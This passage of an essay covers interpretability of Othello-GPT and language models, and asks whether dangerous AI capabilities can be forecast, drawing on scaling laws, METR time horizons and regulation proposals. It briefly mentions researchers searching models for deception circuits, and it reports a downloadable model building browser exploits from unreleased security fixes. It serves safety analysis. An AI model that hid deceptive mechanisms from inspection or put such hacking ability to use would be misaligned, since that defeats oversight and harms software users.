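Othello-GPT, the network that learned the board game from lists of moves alone, is harder to interpret because researchers have found a plausible internal variable but disagree about what the network does with it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that the network tracks the board. A decoder could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, but apparently only if the decoder was complicated and nonlinear.

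A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The complication had arisen because earlier decoders looked for black and white pieces. With the new categories, a simple linear decoder works. Editing the internal board with basic vector arithmetic also changed the network's moves in the expected way. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

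The network almost certainly contains information about the board, and the editing experiments suggest that it uses this information. Researchers still dispute whether it applies something like the rules of Othello to the board or relies on the "bag of heuristics" that critics describe. The 2023 paper found hints that several circuits predict legal moves near the end of a game. Both accounts are compatible with weak emergence, but they differ over how short an explanation of the network can be. A high decoding score can't settle that question, because a network can contain information that contributes little to its predictions.

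The episode also supports Leggett's point about hindsight in physics. The simple description was in the network all along, but researchers missed it until they tried the right categories.

### Tracing large language models

Language models add a further difficulty, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the model using "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has a recognizable meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a language model with these networks and traces how the active features influence one another as the model produces an answer. The result is a graph of the computation for a particular prompt, which is much less general than a formula that covers every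 sum.

The graph describes the stand-in, which matches the original model imperfectly. Researchers can correct the difference for an individual prompt, but Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that this partly defeats the purpose of finding the model's general mechanism. They also tested stand-ins for five families of small open models. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned microbial culture, but after a slight rewording they concerned workplace culture. Some of this instability may come from the models themselves, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed the predicted next token in about a fifth of cases. But Ladner and Althoff also measured the mismatch between stand-in and model directly, and in GPT-2 it grew in the later layers.

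The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Barez and colleagues report that training the stand-ins for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and they consider the method impractical for frontier models, which are far larger. Many recent models also send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, so changing one component can change which subnetworks the token passes through in later layers. Methods that need less computation work on large models, but they usually show only that some piece of information is present. By late 2026 researchers could explain a few small networks almost completely and could partly explain some behaviour of larger ones.

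Explanations are also harder to check in larger models. Nanda and colleagues could compare theirs with the network's answers to all 12,769 possible questions. Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt, so an explanation that holds for the chosen prompts may fail on others, or miss a second circuit that does the same job. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers who search a model for a deception circuit and don't find one to report only that they found none among the components they examined.

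## Does weak emergence make dangerous capabilities predictable?

### The unpredictability argument

More than 31,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories objected to a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities" and said that even the people building these systems could not "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. The letter is short and offers almost no argument for this claim.

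Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, supplied one a few months later, calling it the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". Combined with what they write about how models spread, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers scale it up, but particular abilities can improve suddenly, at sizes nobody foresaw.
2. A general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone can test, and users keep finding better ways to use it after release.
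3. So a model may have an ability that its developers neither expected nor detected.
4. Some abilities could do severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by automating cyberattacks.
5. Once a model is available, other people can quickly copy, steal or adapt it.
6. So developers may learn of a dangerous ability too late to prevent the harm.

Users have often discovered model behaviors that developers missed. They found that telling a model to reason step by step can improve its answers. Years after GPT-3's release, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Models can also spread quickly. Users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on several websites within a week of its announcement.

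Prediction and detection can fail separately. If every sudden jump turned out to be an artefact of scoring, step 1 would be wrong, but developers could still miss an ability that had grown gradually if nobody tested for it. In a shorter article with the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager warn that without intensive testing, dangerous capabilities could remain undetected "until it is too late to avoid severe harm".

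The argument doesn't require strong emergence. It depends on what developers know when they decide to train or release a model, and Anderljung and colleagues claim only that "at present" there is no rigorous way to determine beforehand whether a planned model will be dangerous. The signatories of the open letter also want researchers to make AI systems more interpretable, which suggests they think the systems can be explained, at least in principle. The reply that a capability is only weakly emergent may well be true, but it doesn't contradict any of the premises.

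### "We should be able to see it coming"

Some readers of the "mirage" experiments drew the opposite conclusion. The Stanford HAI article about them has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Schaeffer acknowledged that AGI might have huge consequences but said that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The article concluded that nobody needs to worry about creating AGI by accident.

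The idea also reached Congress, where the House Science Committee wrote, according to CSET, that Wei and colleagues' paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" in the "mirage" paper. That overstates the result, since Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't answer the unpredictability argument, because showing that an ability grew smoothly is different from forecasting it.

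CSET points out that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had found the jumps. CSET considers it a significant unresolved question whether such metrics can predict performance at model sizes that nobody has tested yet. It is fairly obvious how to give partial credit for addition. CSET contrasts this with an experiment in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had groups of researchers plan biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. The work took hundreds of hours, and the model did not seem to help. It is hard to say what to measure in small models to predict when a larger one would start to help.

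Anderljung and colleagues raise the same difficulty for mathematics problems. One could call a wrong answer "less wrong" if it is numerically closer to the right one, or if it results from a single mistaken operation. These two definitions can lead to different forecasts, and forecasters often don't know in advance which definition is better.

Even forecasting the right metric may not be enough to predict a dangerous capability. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps, and the model must get every step right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of steps right will succeed in 13% of its attempts. At 99% it will succeed in 37%, and at 99.9% in about 90%. A forecast of per-step accuracy that was correct to within one percentage point would be excellent by most standards, but it might not be precise enough to predict whether the attack would usually fail or usually work.

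### What irreducibility rules out

Weak emergence seems more worrying than reassuring, because on Bedau's definition a weakly emergent outcome can be derived only by running the system. For a language model, that means training it and then testing it. A meteorologist can simulate a storm without causing one, but a developer who trains a model to find out what it can do has created the model itself, and Anderljung and colleagues note that it could be stolen before its release.

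*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) argues that philosophers have overstated the importance of this kind of unpredictability. It considers several ways to define computational irreducibility precisely.

One way to argue that no shortcut exists is to appeal to the halting problem. No single procedure can settle that problem for every program, but different procedures can each settle it for a broad class of programs. Another way is to compare how quickly the required work grows as a problem gets larger. Such comparisons guarantee which method is faster only for large enough problems, so a shortcut may still exist for smaller ones.

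A third way applies to problems that nobody knows how to solve exactly and efficiently, such as finding the shortest route through many towns. With 100 towns, a computer that used every atom in the universe as a processor would need about 10^62 centuries to find the shortest one. Yet people regularly find good routes, because an approximate answer takes far less work.

Coarse-graining can also make an irreducible process predictable. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on grids of cells that, like the Game of Life, follow simple rules. Some of these grids had seemed to require step-by-step simulation, but when Israeli and Goldenfeld merged neighbouring cells into blocks, the blocks followed a simpler rule that could be used to predict the grids' behaviour, though in less detail.

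Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover every case, extend infinitely far ahead or are perfectly precise, and no science achieves any of these. Forecasts vary in quality, and one can measure how good they are. If two weather forecasters are each right on six days out of ten, but one claims 60% confidence and the other 90%, the first does better on the Brier score, a standard measure where lower is better. The first scores 0.48 and the second 0.66.

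This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that weak emergence makes AI capabilities unpredictable by definition. It also suggests that even quite imprecise forecasts could be useful to developers. A well-calibrated forecast that the next model had a 10% chance of being able to design a pathogen would be reason enough to test it carefully. But Tabatabaei Ghomi shows only that irreducibility doesn't rule out useful forecasts, and someone still has to find a way of making them. Coarse-graining also discards detail. A scaling law reduces a model's performance to its average prediction error, which may leave out whether the model can design a pathogen.

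Strong emergence doesn't guarantee unpredictability either. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could work out the structure of an ammonia molecule from its atoms but could not deduce what ammonia would smell like. Once someone had smelled it, a law connecting the structure with the smell would let anyone predict how the next bottle would smell. Broad thought such laws could be perfectly regular even though nobody could derive them from laws about the parts.

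A strongly emergent property could therefore be easy to predict once people had observed it, while a weakly emergent one, such as the fate of the R pentomino, could remain unknown until someone ran the system. Broad's example also applies to a developer with a new model. Experience with one model that can write computer viruses might make it easy to predict which later models will be able to, but it couldn't have helped the developer predict that the first one would.

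### How good the forecasts have been

Scaling laws predict a model's average error well, but its performance on a particular task is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which another team had tested language models. Scores improved smoothly enough to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, as the models' average error fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low and then shot up.

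Small differences in test setup could change the pattern. On one set of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in one team's experiments but improved steadily in another's, which offered more answer choices and differed in other ways. Some irregularities were less serious than they looked. For example, a reading test in one study seemed to show no trend only because the models were too similar in average error. The 39% figure describes how closely the curves fit a simple pattern, not how often forecasts succeed. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the problem.

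*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a newer technique that looks promising, in which a neural network learns from the records of many publicly available models and then extends a partly completed curve of task scores. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. The method also worked on tasks and model families that it had not encountered in training. But it needs earlier scores on the task, and a low average error can hide a large error on a single task. If all 66 tasks count equally, an error of 60 points on one task and about 1.1 on each of the others would give the same average.

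*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that task scores often follow simple curves under controlled conditions, but notes that forecasts of task scores have generally been much noisier than forecasts of average error. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that nobody had tested earlier forecasting methods on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming. Those tasks seem closer to designing a weapon or attacking a computer network than most tasks researchers had used.

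Expert forecasters have a mixed record too. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021, forecasters greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022. Their forecasts a year later were much more accurate.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a more recent forecasting error about the "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. In January 2026, when the record was roughly five hours, Cotra's central forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a likely range of about 15 to 40. Within two months METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecasts "much too conservative".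 The new estimate was very uncertain, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November. METR was using new, harder tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones, but Cotra's January forecast looks better now than it did in March.

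Kinniment and colleagues also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase in a year. Between 2019 and 2025, they had doubled a little less than twice a year, for an annual increase of just under fourfold. Starting from five hours, horizons would reach just under 20 hours after a year at the older rate and about 50 hours at the newer one. Even if progress is smooth at both rates, people may have much less time than they expected.

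In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate of growth, an error of that size would move the date when models reach a given horizon a little over four months earlier or later.

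A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has also risen faster than expected. The research group Epoch AI produces it by combining many tests into a single score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. This was higher than one would have predicted from the trend before the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

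The faster progress may not extend to every skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training and computers can easily check the answers. Forecasters may therefore need to know which skills developers plan to train as well as how large the next model will be.

AI may also be changing the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI is helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR reports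 that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even researchers with access to it, at both organizations, were unsure what to make of it.

### Forecasting one dangerous skill

These forecasts mostly concern overall ability or average scores, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it has particular skills, such as breaking into a web browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI learned this by testing the model. Because anyone can download the model's weights, nobody can now recall every copy.

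Anderljung and colleagues had warned about offensive hacking in 2023, so the general danger was no surprise, although they believed at the time that no broadly capable model yet posed a severe risk to public safety. But a developer can't predict which model will be the first to attack software, or how cheaply it will do so, just from knowing that AI will probably learn to do this some day or from a score of 174 on an index.

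A general measure can sometimes help predict a specific skill. Du and colleagues found that models began to improve on certain exam questions once their average error fell below a threshold. If a dangerous skill had a similar threshold, developers could watch for later models approaching it. But they could locate the threshold only after some models had crossed it. The threshold might also shift if developers changed the training text or users found a better way to prompt the model.

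Anderljung and colleagues considered several rules that regulators could apply before training, including one that would cover every general-purpose model trained with more than about 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is a very rough predictor of danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. Its advantage is that regulators can apply it without guessing which skill will appear.

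Developers can also make up for poor forecasts by increasing capabilities in small steps and testing each model before release. Anderljung and colleagues recommend both. Testing works best if testers know what to look for and have time to look. CSET notes that after GPT-4's release, researchers took almost a year to develop and run the trials of whether it could help people plan biological attacks. And if tests don't find a skill, the model may still have it.
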